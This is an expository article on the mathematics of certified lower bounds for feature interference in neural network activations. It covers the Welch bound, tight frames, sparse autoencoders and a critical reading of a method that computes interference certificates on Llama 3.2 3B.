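# Certified Bounds on Feature Interference in Neural Network Activations

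## Features, overlap and what a certificate asserts

A certified bound on feature interference is a proven minimum for how much certain directions, fitted to the internal states of a neural network, overlap with one another. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks do what they do. Its mathematics comes from signal processing and from frame theory, which studies sets of vectors that may outnumber the dimensions of their space.

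### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then produces a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation. One can picture the activation as an arrow in d-dimensional space. Much interpretability research assumes that particular directions in this space correspond to properties of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. These properties are called features, though no definition of the term is fully satisfactory. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and uses the one in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

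The additive model makes the assumption exact. Feature i has a direction wᵢ and, on a given input, a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation h is then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

with one term per feature. The strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways; only the last step, from strengths to activation, is a sum. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, report something similar for a vision network: its representation of an elephant plus its representation of a pink ball comes close to its representation of a picture with both. The fit is approximate. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, allow for a residual term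 that covers noise and whatever the features leave out.

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to each other. If a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps can be small, because the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn superposition when trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. The result depended on how often each feature was zero. When features were rarely zero, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. The team thought it very unclear which of these findings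 carry over to real networks, and some researchers still doubt that superposition is common in language models.

### Three features in a plane

Overlap causes interference. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If all the directions had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, this would return fᵢ exactly. When directions overlap, the reading also includes a share of the other active features.

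The three unit vectors w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) lie in a plane at 120° to one another, and the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the two absent features get false readings. If strengths are never negative, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects the readings to 1, 0 and 0. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that three features can share two dimensions and still be recovered exactly, at any strength, as long as only one is active at a time.

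Recovering the strengths is harder when two features are active. With strengths 1, 0.4 and 0, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU sets the last two to zero, which loses the second feature. The activation still contains enough information to recover all three strengths. Because the three directions add up to zero, two sets of strengths produce the same activation only if they differ by the same amount in all three entries, and only one such set has a zero and no negative entries. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives that set, which is the original 1, 0.4 and 0. A decoder is any procedure that turns an activation into estimated strengths, so a decoder slightly more complex than the ReLU can recover both active features.

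When all three features are active at equal strength, the activation is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. No decoder can therefore return the right answer for both inputs.

### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A trained network comes with no list of its feature directions, so analysts estimate them from a large sample of activations. The result is a dictionary: m directions, called atoms, chosen so that each activation is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns the dictionary and the weights together. In the form set out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), it computes a code

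z = ReLU(W h + b)

with one entry per atom, and rebuilds the activation as h′ = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where the a's are the atoms. Training adjusts W, b and the atoms to make ‖h − h′‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|) small. The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction. The sum of absolute values makes activity expensive, which pushes most entries of the code to zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

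The width m is the analyst's choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets it as a chosen multiple of the activation's dimension. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer language model, and Anthropic's summary of the paper describes the result as a decomposition of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Such a figure measures the dictionary, not the number of features the network itself represents. Elhage and colleagues had already listed the difficulty of knowing how many features to look for as one drawback of this approach.

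### Lower bounds and recovery guarantees

A lower bound on interference proves that at least a certain amount of overlap exists, while a recovery guarantee proves that some decoder can read the features correctly despite the overlap. Neither implies the other, though they are easily confused because both are theorems about overlapping directions.

The triangle shows why. The squared inner products between different directions, counting each pair in both orders, sum to 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. This is the smallest sum possible for three unit vectors in a plane, by a version of the Welch bound, the classical lower bound on overlap among unit vectors. The lower bound equals the true value, so no stronger bound is possible. But the bound is the same whether one feature is active and the ReLU recovers it exactly, or all three are active and every decoder fails.

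A lower bound of zero does not rule out overlap. Two vectors can be at right angles in a plane, so a bound that depends only on the number of vectors and dimensions is zero for any pair. A particular pair may still point the same way, and then no decoder can tell which of the two features is active. Successful recovery does not imply any overlap, since directions at right angles give perfect readings.

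One difference is that the lower bound needs only the directions, while a recovery guarantee must also specify which features may be active together, which decoder reads them and how much error is acceptable. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features that point opposite ways along a single dimension, each present independently with probability p. Their inner product is −1 for every p. A ReLU decoder accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99% at p = 0.01 and only a third at p = 0.4. The best linear decoder accounts for exactly half at every p, so the overlap alone does not determine which decoder is better.

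*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for features that are on or off and a decoder that applies a linear reading followed by a bias and a ReLU. If the active features are random and the dictionary's overlap is low and evenly spread, the decoder identifies them with high probability when up to the order of d/log m are active at once. For the worst possible choice of active features, the paper gives a separate criterion that can be computed for a given dictionary.

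Guarantees of this sort come from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a long list of numbers from a short list of measurements. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) consider an unknown signal and a much smaller number of measurements, each the inner product of the signal with a test signal. Infinitely many signals fit the measurements. But if most entries of the true signal are zero, it is the candidate with the smallest sum of absolute values, provided that the measurement matrix, whose rows are the test signals, satisfies a condition called restricted isometry (roughly, the columns in every small group are nearly at right angles to each other). With noisy measurements, the error is at most proportional to the noise. These guarantees assume that whoever recovers the signal knows the measurement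 matrix.

The analogy between superposition and compressed sensing goes back to Elhage and colleagues. The feature strengths correspond to the sparse signal, the feature directions form the measurement matrix, and the activation is the short list of measurements. They also noted limits to the analogy. Their toy network has to read features with one linear map and a ReLU, whereas compressed sensing can solve an optimization problem for every signal. Compressed sensing theorems also require a matrix with suitable structure, but the toy network learns its own and often ignores some features to make others easier to recover.

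The larger obstacle to applying the theorems to a trained network is that nobody knows the matrix. Klindt and colleagues call the assumption of a known projection unrealistic and turn to dictionary learning instead, which adds the problem of finding the directions. Gleichman and Eldar (2010), in *Blind Compressed Sensing*, proved that if the basis in which the signals are sparse is unknown, compressed measurements cannot determine the signals without a further constraint, however many signals one collects. For ordinary dictionary learning, they restate conditions that determine the dictionary up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. One condition requires every group of k atoms to be active together in at least k + 1 samples. For groups of three from 4,096 atoms, that is about 46 billion samples. Gleichman and Eldar note that far fewer seem to be enough in practice, but the proof does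 not cover those smaller samples. A recovery theorem applied to a fitted dictionary is therefore about how to read that dictionary, whether or not the network uses the same directions.

### Judging a bound

A certificate is a number computed from a specific dictionary or dataset that provably bounds a stated quantity. It is valid if the inequality holds, but a valid bound can still be vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, as a lower bound of zero on a sum of squares does. A bound is tight if it is close to the true value and loose if it is far from it. For a lower bound, slack is the measured quantity divided by the bound, so a slack of 1 means the bound is exact. In a hall with 300 people in it, "at least 0" is vacuous, "at least 40" is loose and "at least 290" is tight.

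Whether a bound is informative depends on the question. If an inspector is checking whether a crowd exceeds a fire limit of 250, a bound of "at least 260" shows that it does, but "at least 240" leaves the question open, even though the two bounds are about equally tight.

In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) sorted activations from a layer of the language model Llama 3.2 3B, where d is 3,072, into clusters and fitted a separate dictionary to each of 40 clusters. Javidnia then projected the atoms into a lower-dimensional subspace and computed a lower bound on a weighted sum of squared overlaps among selected atoms. In one run the bound was positive for 35 clusters and vacuous for the other five. Among the 35, the median slack, meaning the measured value divided by the bound, was about 7 and the smallest was about 1.2. Slack never fell below 1, as must be the case if the theorem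 and the code are both right, so this result checks the code but adds nothing to the theorem. Javidnia describes a simpler version of the bound, which applies a single minimum weight to every pair of atoms, as "mathematically correct but often practically weak".

A phrase like "certified interference in a language model" can refer to three claims of different scope. The inequality behind Javidnia's numbers is a theorem about all sets of unit vectors, so no experiment could overturn it. The 35 positive bounds are facts about dictionaries that one person fitted to particular text with particular settings. The claim that Llama's own features interfere is about the model itself, and it also assumes that the dictionary atoms match directions the network uses.

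Javidnia repeated the procedure with 128, 256 and 512 atoms per cluster, found positive bounds for 85% to 90% of clusters each time, and took this as a sign that the result does not depend on one configuration. The repeats support that conclusion about the procedure, but they do not test the premise about the model, because the analyst chooses the number of atoms and the bound depends on that number. Any five unit vectors in a plane have a total squared overlap of at least 7.5, against 1.5 for three, so an analyst who refits the same activations with five atoms instead of three raises the certified minimum fivefold without changing the network. If the network stores only two features in that plane, at right angles, those features do not overlap at all, but a three-atom dictionary fitted to its activations would still produce a valid, non-vacuous certificate of 1.5.

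## The minimum overlap of a dictionary wider than its space

The minimum overlaps of 1.5 for three atoms in a plane and 7.5 for five come from the same formula. For any m unit vectors in d dimensions, the total squared overlap, over all pairs in both orders, is at least m²/d − m. L. R. Welch published a family of such bounds in 1974 for communication systems in which many signals share a channel and each receiver picks up a little of the others. Welch's proof was analytical, while Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, derive the whole family from the geometry of the vectors. Their proof of the first and most widely used bound needs only a few facts about matrices.

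### Deriving the bound

Let A be the d × m matrix whose columns are the atoms a₁, …, a_m, each of length 1. The Gram matrix G = AᵀA is the m × m matrix with the inner product ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ in row i and column j. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the atoms, so they all equal 1. The other entries are the overlaps. For the triangle in the previous section, every off-diagonal entry is −1/2.

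The proof works with the eigenvalues of G, which are the factors by which G stretches m special directions at right angles to one another. They add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which here is m. None of them is negative. And at most d of them differ from zero, because G first applies A, which squeezes lists of m numbers into a space of only d dimensions and so sends at least m − d independent directions to zero. (In matrix terms, G has rank at most d.)

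So at most d numbers share a total of m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at m/d each, which gives d × (m/d)² = m²/d. For a symmetric matrix like G, the squared eigenvalues add up to the same number as the squares of all the entries. The diagonal entries account for m of that number, and the overlaps must supply the rest:

sum of ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² over all i ≠ j ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d.

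The triangle's eigenvalues are 3/2, 3/2 and 0. Their squares add up to 4.5, and subtracting the diagonal's 3 leaves 1.5.

There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the mean squared overlap is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The largest squared overlap is at least the mean. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute overlap between two different atoms, is therefore at least the square root of the same expression. Most people call this last form "the Welch bound".

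For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, m²/d is about 349,525, and subtracting m gives a total squared overlap of at least 333,141. This total is large because it sums over 268 million ordered pairs. The mean squared overlap is at least 0.00124, so the largest overlap is at least 0.035, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°. For individual pairs, the bound guarantees only that the worst one is at least about 2° away from a right angle.

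If the dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions (m ≤ d), the formula gives zero or a negative number, so the bound is vacuous. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) therefore writes the mean form as the larger of zero and (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

### Dictionaries that attain the minimum

The proof of the total uses a single inequality, so a dictionary attains the minimum exactly when all d nonzero eigenvalues equal m/d, or equivalently when AAᵀ = (m/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. Frame theorists call such a dictionary a unit-norm tight frame. Its atoms cover the space evenly, in the sense that the squared readings of an activation add up to m/d times its squared length, whatever its direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that multiplying each atom by its reading, adding the results and dividing by m/d gives back the original activation exactly. This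 does not recover the feature strengths that produced the activation.

The bound on the largest overlap takes one more step, from the mean to the maximum, and this step loses nothing only if all the overlaps have the same absolute size. A tight frame with that property, such as the triangle, is called an equiangular tight frame. The regular pentagon is tight, so its total is exactly 7.5, but neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. Its largest overlap is therefore 0.81 in absolute size, while the Welch bound for five vectors in a plane is √(7.5/20), or 0.61. Unit-norm tight frames exist whenever m is at least d, but *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) points out that there are known sizes at which no equiangular ones can exist. At those sizes, no dictionary reaches the bound on the largest overlap.

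A dictionary can reach the minimum total and still be badly designed. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a simple example made by stacking copies of one orthonormal basis. With 21 copies of a basis for 768 dimensions, the dictionary has 16,128 atoms. Each atom coincides with 20 others and is at right angles to the rest, so the total is 16,128 × 20 = 322,560, exactly the minimum for that size. The mean squared overlap is 0.00124, as in the example above. But the largest overlap is 1, and no decoder can tell which of 21 identical atoms was active.

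### Reading with a separate matrix

The Gram matrix describes the interference when each feature is read by taking an inner product with its own atom. A sparse autoencoder's encoder instead uses a separate readout vector for each atom. This raises the question of whether well-chosen readout vectors could avoid the interference even though the atoms overlap.

Using readout vectors that differ from the atoms cannot lower the minimum total interference, provided that each reading responds at full strength to its own atom. Let gᵢ be the readout vector for atom i, and let Mᵢⱼ = ⟨gᵢ, aⱼ⟩ be the value of reading i when atom j alone is active with strength 1. The diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ is the gain of reading i, and the other entries in its row are cross-talk. Borobia and colleagues prove that if every gain equals 1, the squared cross-talk terms add up to at least m(m − d)/d, the same minimum as when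 the atoms themselves are the readout vectors.

M need not be symmetric, so its eigenvalues no longer determine the sum of its squared entries. The proof therefore uses singular values instead. At most d of them are nonzero, because M still factors through d dimensions. Their sum is at least the trace, m, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the squared entries sum to at least m²/d. The m unit gains on the diagonal contribute m, so the squares of the off-diagonal entries sum to at least m²/d − m.

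The condition on the gains is essential. Borobia and colleagues show why with the three directions at 120°. Let the readout vectors be the atoms themselves, multiplied by 1/10 for the first and 1/20 for the other two. The table M is then

| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reading 2 | −0.025 | 0.05 | −0.025 |
| Reading 3 | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0.05 |

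The largest cross-talk is 0.05, a tenth of the Welch bound of 0.5 for three vectors in a plane. But the readings have merely become fainter. Dividing each row by its own gain restores 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, which meets the bound exactly. For any readout whose gains are not zero, the quantity with a lower limit is the ratio of interference to gain:

largest |Mᵢⱼ| / |Mᵢᵢ| over all i ≠ j ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

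Borobia and colleagues also report that a gradient optimizer uses this loophole when the gains are free to vary. The same problem can affect measurements of cross-talk between an SAE's encoder and decoder. The training loss does not force the gains to equal 1, so low raw cross-talk may only reflect low gains. Comparing it with the bound requires first dividing each row by its diagonal entry.

In frame theory, *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) generalizes the Welch bound to dual frames, which are pairs of dictionaries where one supplies the readings and the other uses them to rebuild every vector exactly. It assumes that every gain equals d/m, which is 0.047 for 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions. Cross-talk figures from that setting therefore need rescaling before they can be compared with unit-gain figures.

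### From overlap to reconstruction error

Calculating a reconstruction error from overlap requires specifying the form of the strengths and the readout. Shi and colleagues work out the case in which the activation is a noiseless weighted sum of atoms and the strengths have mean zero and are isotropic, meaning that they have the same variance σ² and are uncorrelated with each other.

A tied readout uses the atoms as readout vectors. Its expected squared error, summed over all m strengths, is σ² times the total squared overlap, so it is at least σ²m(m − d)/d. An untied readout may use any vectors. It would be perfect if M were the identity matrix, but the identity has rank m and M has rank at most d. M can therefore match the identity along at most d directions, which makes the error at least σ²(m − d). A unit-norm tight frame attains both minimums, and its tied error is m/d times its best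 untied error.

If the example dictionary were tight, the tied readout would have an error of 333,141σ² and the best untied linear readout an error of 15,616σ², a ratio of about 21. Estimating every strength as zero, without using the activation, gives an error of 16,384σ². The tied readout's error would therefore be about 20 times this baseline, and the best untied readout would reduce the baseline error by less than 5%.

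The 21-fold improvement also sounds better than it is. For a tight frame, the best untied readout is the tied readout multiplied by d/m. It uses the same directions but returns smaller values, so gain and cross-talk shrink together and their ratio doesn't change. All of the improvement comes from this shrinkage, which the unit-gain condition rules out. Both results are correct, but only one requires unit gain, so a report that moves from one to the other without mentioning the gain will mislead.

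Sparsity does not improve the best linear readout when features are active independently and have equal variances. Such features are isotropic once their means are subtracted, so the best linear readout accounts for a share d/m of their total variance, however rarely they are active. For two on-or-off features along one dimension, this share is the half found earlier. But if features are correlated so that their strengths vary only within a small enough subspace of all possible combinations, one linear map may recover them all.

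### What the choice of width does

The bound depends on d, which the model fixes, and m, which the analyst chooses. For a layer with 768 dimensions, the three forms of the bound change with dictionary width as follows.

| Atoms (m) | Total squared overlap, at least | Mean squared overlap, at least | Largest overlap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 0.00065 | 0.026 |
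| 4,096 | 17,749 | 0.00106 | 0.033 |
| 16,384 | 333,141 | 0.00124 | 0.035 |
| 65,536 | 5,526,869 | 0.00129 | 0.036 |

Once m is well above d, the total grows roughly as m²/d. Increasing m from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms multiplies the total by more than 16 but raises the mean per pair by less than 4%, because the mean levels off near 1/d, or 0.0013. The bound on the largest overlap levels off near 1/√d, or 0.036.

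The minimum overlap, which rose from three atoms to five in a plane, therefore keeps rising without limit as the dictionary gets wider. Borobia and colleagues note that a dead atom, one that never activates on the data, still has a direction and is still part of the geometry, although it changes nothing that the model computes. Adding 49,152 dead atoms to the example dictionary would raise its certified total from about 333,000 to 5.5 million. The same formula bounds the overlap of q selected atoms in an r-dimensional subspace, with q and r in place of m and d, which is the form that Javidnia computed for Llama.

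A certified total therefore means little unless the width is reported with it, and the mean is better for comparing dictionaries of different widths. Even the mean depends on width when m is only a few times d, as the second row of the table shows. Published dictionaries follow the formula fairly closely. Borobia and colleagues computed the lowest mean cross-talk that any unit-gain linear readout could achieve on three dictionaries for one layer of the language model Pythia-160m. This value stayed about 7% above the formula's minimum as the width increased from 5.3 to 85.3 times d.

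Welch's higher-order bounds are of little help at these sizes. They replace squared overlaps with fourth powers, sixth powers and so on, which give more weight to the largest overlaps. Datta and colleagues show that the fourth-power bound is vacuous unless m exceeds d(d + 1)/2, which is 295,296 atoms for 768 dimensions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, state the whole family of bounds for SAE dictionaries, and their main experiments use 65,536 atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The fourth-power bound would need more than 2.6 million atoms there. The ordinary bound does apply and gives a largest overlap of at least 0.02.

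### Nonlinear decoders, task loss and joint activity

Borobia and colleagues distinguish between recovering the strengths of all features and deciding which features are active. When there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout can recover every combination of strengths exactly. Deciding which features are active is often still possible, because interference causes an error only if it pushes a feature's reading across the threshold for counting as active. For example, suppose the largest overlap in a dictionary is 0.04 and only one feature is active, with strength 1. That feature's reading is 1 and no other reading exceeds 0.04, so any threshold between those values classifies every feature correctly.

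Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the same mechanism for a ReLU decoder. The overlaps push the readings of inactive features slightly away from zero, a small negative bias moves them all below zero, and the ReLU sets them to exactly zero. They prove that this works for equiangular tight frames, the dictionaries that attain the Welch bound, if the number of active features is at most on the order of √d.

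The bound does not limit the model's performance on its task either. Shi and colleagues caution that their error bounds concern the linear reconstruction of strengths at one place in the network and do not directly bound a downstream loss. Later layers may not use most of those strengths. Miller and colleagues connect overlap to outputs by assuming that the outputs depend on the features in a simple, specified way. Their theorem puts an upper limit on how much intervening on one feature can distort the output, and the limit falls as the mean squared overlap falls. Low overlap therefore guarantees limited distortion in their setting, but high overlap does not guarantee any, since the actual distortion can be far below the limit.

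Finally, as with the triangle, the bound is the same however many features are active. The certified total for the example dictionary is always 333,141, but the interference in a reading grows as more atoms become active. Suppose the dictionary is a tight frame and k other atoms, chosen at random, are active with random strengths of +1 or −1. The typical (root-mean-square) interference is then √(k × 0.00124), which is 0.035 with one other atom active, 0.28 with 64, and 4.5 with all of them, against a signal of 1.

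It also matters which features are active together. Borobia and colleagues show that the expected squared cross-talk of a unit-gain linear readout depends only on the average squares of the feature strengths and the average products of pairs of strengths. The products matter because when two features both disturb a third, their effects may add or cancel. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds, in synthetic data and in internet text, that small networks trained on correlated features can arrange the directions so that features that tend to occur together help each other to be read correctly. This happens especially when the network has few dimensions or when training penalizes large weights. In such a network, some of the overlap that the bound counts as interference improves the reconstruction.

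## Computing an interference certificate on a language model

The Welch formula holds for any q unit vectors in r dimensions. To apply it to a language model, an analyst must choose the vectors, the dimensions, and which overlaps matter. Javidnia makes these choices separately for different kinds of text, reasoning that a single dictionary may not describe a layer in every context. The model's loss then determines how much each pair of atoms counts.

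### From activations to interaction weights

The main run uses the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B and records its 3,072-dimensional activations at layer 16. The text is a mix of Wikipedia articles, web pages and code. Javidnia kept every eighth token, about 200,000 in all, and sorted their activations into 128 clusters with k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest cluster centre. The certificates cover 40 of these clusters.

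Each cluster's dictionary has 256 atoms in the main run and 128 or 512 in others. The dictionaries are fitted by sparse coding, which, like an SAE, looks for atoms that can be combined a few at a time to rebuild each activation. Javidnia calls these dictionaries overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than dimensions. A dictionary of 256 atoms in 3,072 dimensions can only be overcomplete in the smaller subspace into which the procedure later projects the atoms.

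The next step estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each atom. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its gradient g is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each entry of the activation, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases. The inner product uᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, g⟩ is therefore the rate at which the loss rises as atom i gets stronger. Javidnia collects 512 gradients per cluster and averages the products uᵢuⱼ over them, which fills an m × m matrix F. The interaction weight of atoms i and j is

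ωᵢⱼ = |Fᵢⱼ| / √((Fᵢᵢ + ε)(Fⱼⱼ + ε)),

where ε is a positive constant that prevents division by zero.

The weights lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that on four tokens u₁ is 2, −1, 0 and 1, while u₂ is 4, −2, 0 and 2. Since u₂ is twice u₁, their weight is 1 if ε is negligible. If u₃ is 1, 1, 3 and −1, its products with u₁ are 2, −1, 0 and −1, which add up to zero, so the weight for u₁ and u₃ is 0. The absolute value is needed because some entries of F are negative, and without it, greater overlap between the atoms of such a pair would lower the total interference.

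### From interaction weights to a bound

The matrix F also determines how many dimensions the procedure keeps. If λ₁, …, λₘ are its eigenvalues, its effective rank is

R = (λ₁ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₘ²).

R counts the eigenvalues but gives small ones little weight. Ten equal eigenvalues give exactly 10. If one of the ten is 9 and the others are 1, R is 18²/90 = 3.6. The procedure rounds R up to a whole number r, here 4. Neuroscientists call R the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that the R largest eigenvalues typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

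Principal component analysis then finds the directions, all at right angles, along which the cluster's activations vary most. The procedure keeps the first r of them, projects every atom onto the subspace they span, and rescales the result to length 1. Call the rescaled atoms âᵢ. The last choice is a subset of q atoms in which every pair has an interaction weight of at least τ. Javidnia calls such a subset consequential, and certifies that

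sum of ωᵢⱼ⟨âᵢ, âⱼ⟩² over all i ≠ j in the subset ≥ τ(q²/r − q),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

The proof adds one step to the Welch bound. The q rescaled atoms are unit vectors in r dimensions, so their squared overlaps sum to at least q²/r − q. Each squared overlap has a weight of at least τ, so the weighted sum is at least τ(q²/r − q).

For τ = 0.1, r = 10 and q = 25, q²/r is 62.5. Subtracting q leaves 37.5, and multiplying by τ gives a certified minimum of 3.75. This number is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the number of pairs and their weights. Dividing the unweighted 37.5 by the 600 ordered pairs gives a mean squared overlap of 0.0625, or a typical overlap of 0.25 within the ten dimensions.

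Javidnia defines a consequential subset but does not state how the procedure finds one or what value τ takes, and links to a code repository instead. The omission does not affect validity, because the inequality holds for every subset at once. An analyst may therefore try thousands of subsets and report the one with the largest bound without correcting for the search. Finding the largest subset for a given τ is a version of the maximum clique problem, which is NP-hard, so a practical program would normally return a large subset that may not be the largest.

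The choice affects the size of the bound. Lowering τ admits more atoms, and because q is squared in the bound, a large subset with weak links can give a larger bound than a small one with strong links. With r = 10, a subset of 15 atoms at τ = 0.2 certifies 1.5, while 40 atoms at τ = 0.05 certify 6. Reports of such a certificate should therefore include q, r and τ. Javidnia's tables give coverage, slack and correlations but none of these three values.

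### How many clusters get a positive bound

Javidnia repeated the computation with other random seeds, widths, layers and models, each time on 40 clusters.

| Run | Clusters with a positive bound, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16, five random seeds | 34–35 |
| Llama, layer 16, widths of 128, 256 and 512 | 34–36 |
| Llama, six layers from 4 to 24 | 35–39 |
| Llama, layer 16, activations sorted into 64 clusters | 36 |
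| Llama, layer 16, activations sorted into 256 clusters | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 40 |

Coverage was 85–90% across seeds and widths on Llama, 95% on Qwen and 100% on Gemma. These figures are central to Javidnia's case for the method. Discussions of interference are usually qualitative, but this method gives a number that anyone with the model can compute and that stays positive in most clusters from run to run. Javidnia calls this stability essential if jamming (the paper's word for local overload) is to count as "a structural property of the chart rather than a modelling artefact". A chart is a cluster with its local description.

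Choosing a small τ can produce high coverage. Since q²/r − q equals q(q − r)/r, the bound is positive whenever the subset has more than r atoms, however small τ is. If r is below 256 and no weight is zero, an analyst could get a positive, though probably tiny, bound by taking all 256 atoms and setting τ to the smallest weight. Coverage of 87.5% therefore depends on how small a τ the selection rule allows, as well as on the model, and is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

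Small r and large weights are also likely to occur together. If the diagonal entries of F are all equal and ε is negligible, the root-mean-square interaction weight is √((m/R − 1)/(m − 1)). For m = 256 atoms, that is 0.31 when the effective rank R is 10 and 0.08 when R is 100. So if a cluster's loss gradients lie in only a few directions, r is small and the weights are large, and both raise the bound. The measured overlaps do not enter the formula, and a positive certificate is largely a sign that the gradients are concentrated in this way.

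### Orthogonal atoms with a positive certificate

Every dictionary in these runs has fewer atoms than the layer has dimensions, so its atoms could all be orthogonal in the layer itself, and the Welch bound on the unprojected atoms is zero. The positive bounds come entirely from the projection to r dimensions.

This can happen with just two atoms in a plane. Let a₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and a₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Their inner product is zero, so an inner product with each atom recovers both strengths perfectly. Projecting both atoms onto the first axis gives 1/√2 for each, and rescaling to unit length gives 1, so the two become identical. With q = 2 and r = 1, the unweighted bound is 4/1 − 2 = 2, and the measured total is also 2, one for each order of the pair. The certificate is valid, positive and exact for the projected atoms, even though the original atoms do not overlap.

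The inner product of two atoms is the sum of a part inside the chosen subspace and a part outside it. Here those parts are 1/2 and −1/2, so they cancel. Projection discards the −1/2, and rescaling then doubles the remaining 1/2 to 1. Rescaling also hides how much of each atom survived the projection, so an atom with 1% of its squared length in the subspace counts as much as one that lies wholly inside it.

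Projecting can still be reasonable if the activations in a cluster hardly vary outside the r directions. A decoder can then make little use of differences between atoms outside the subspace, so the overlap inside it is what matters. This is easy to check from the share of activation variance that the r directions capture and the share of each atom's squared length that they retain. Javidnia does not tabulate either share.

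The procedure does not ensure that the first share is high, because r comes from the loss gradients while the directions come from the variance of the activations. In an extreme case in the plane, the activations vary mainly along the first axis but the loss depends only on the second coordinate. All the gradients then point along the second axis, so F has a single nonzero eigenvalue and r = 1. Since u₂ is always −u₁, the interaction weight is 1. Principal component analysis, which uses only the activations, selects the first axis. The procedure therefore gives two orthogonal atoms a certificate of 2, at the highest possible weight, in a direction that the loss ignores.

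The proof works for any r-dimensional subspace, so an analyst could instead project onto the directions in which the gradients are largest. This would change the measured overlap and leave the bound the same, because the bound's formula contains r but not the directions.

### Weights from the observed next token

F averages products of gradients computed with the token that came next in the text, which makes it an empirical Fisher matrix. The Fisher information matrix instead averages these products over next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Javidnia describes F as a Fisher or Gauss–Newton metric, which would make the weights a measure of how the model's predictions respond to joint changes in two atoms. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that people often mistake the empirical Fisher for the Fisher or the Gauss–Newton matrix, though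 in general it equals neither.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the model gives one a probability of 0.9. The squared gradient of the loss with respect to that token's log-odds is 0.01 if the likely token comes next and 0.81 if the unlikely one does. The Fisher value averages these two numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it is 0.09 whichever token comes next. The empirical version uses only the squared gradient for the token that came next, so it is nine times too small in the first case and nine times too large in the second.

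Over a long text, the average is correct if the likely token follows 90% of the time. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) tie the size of the gap to how closely the model's predictions match the distribution that produced the data. They argue that the conditions for the two matrices to converge are unlikely to hold in practice, and that the empirical version need not capture the curvature of the loss. Their analysis concerns gradients with respect to a model's parameters, but the same distinction applies to gradients with respect to activations.

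The inequality still holds, since it is valid for any nonnegative weights, but the meaning of "consequential" changes. A high weight shows that the loss was sensitive to two atoms on the same observed tokens, in a fairly constant proportion, but not that changing both together has a special effect. Sampling the next token from the model before computing each gradient would bring F closer to its description with little extra compute.

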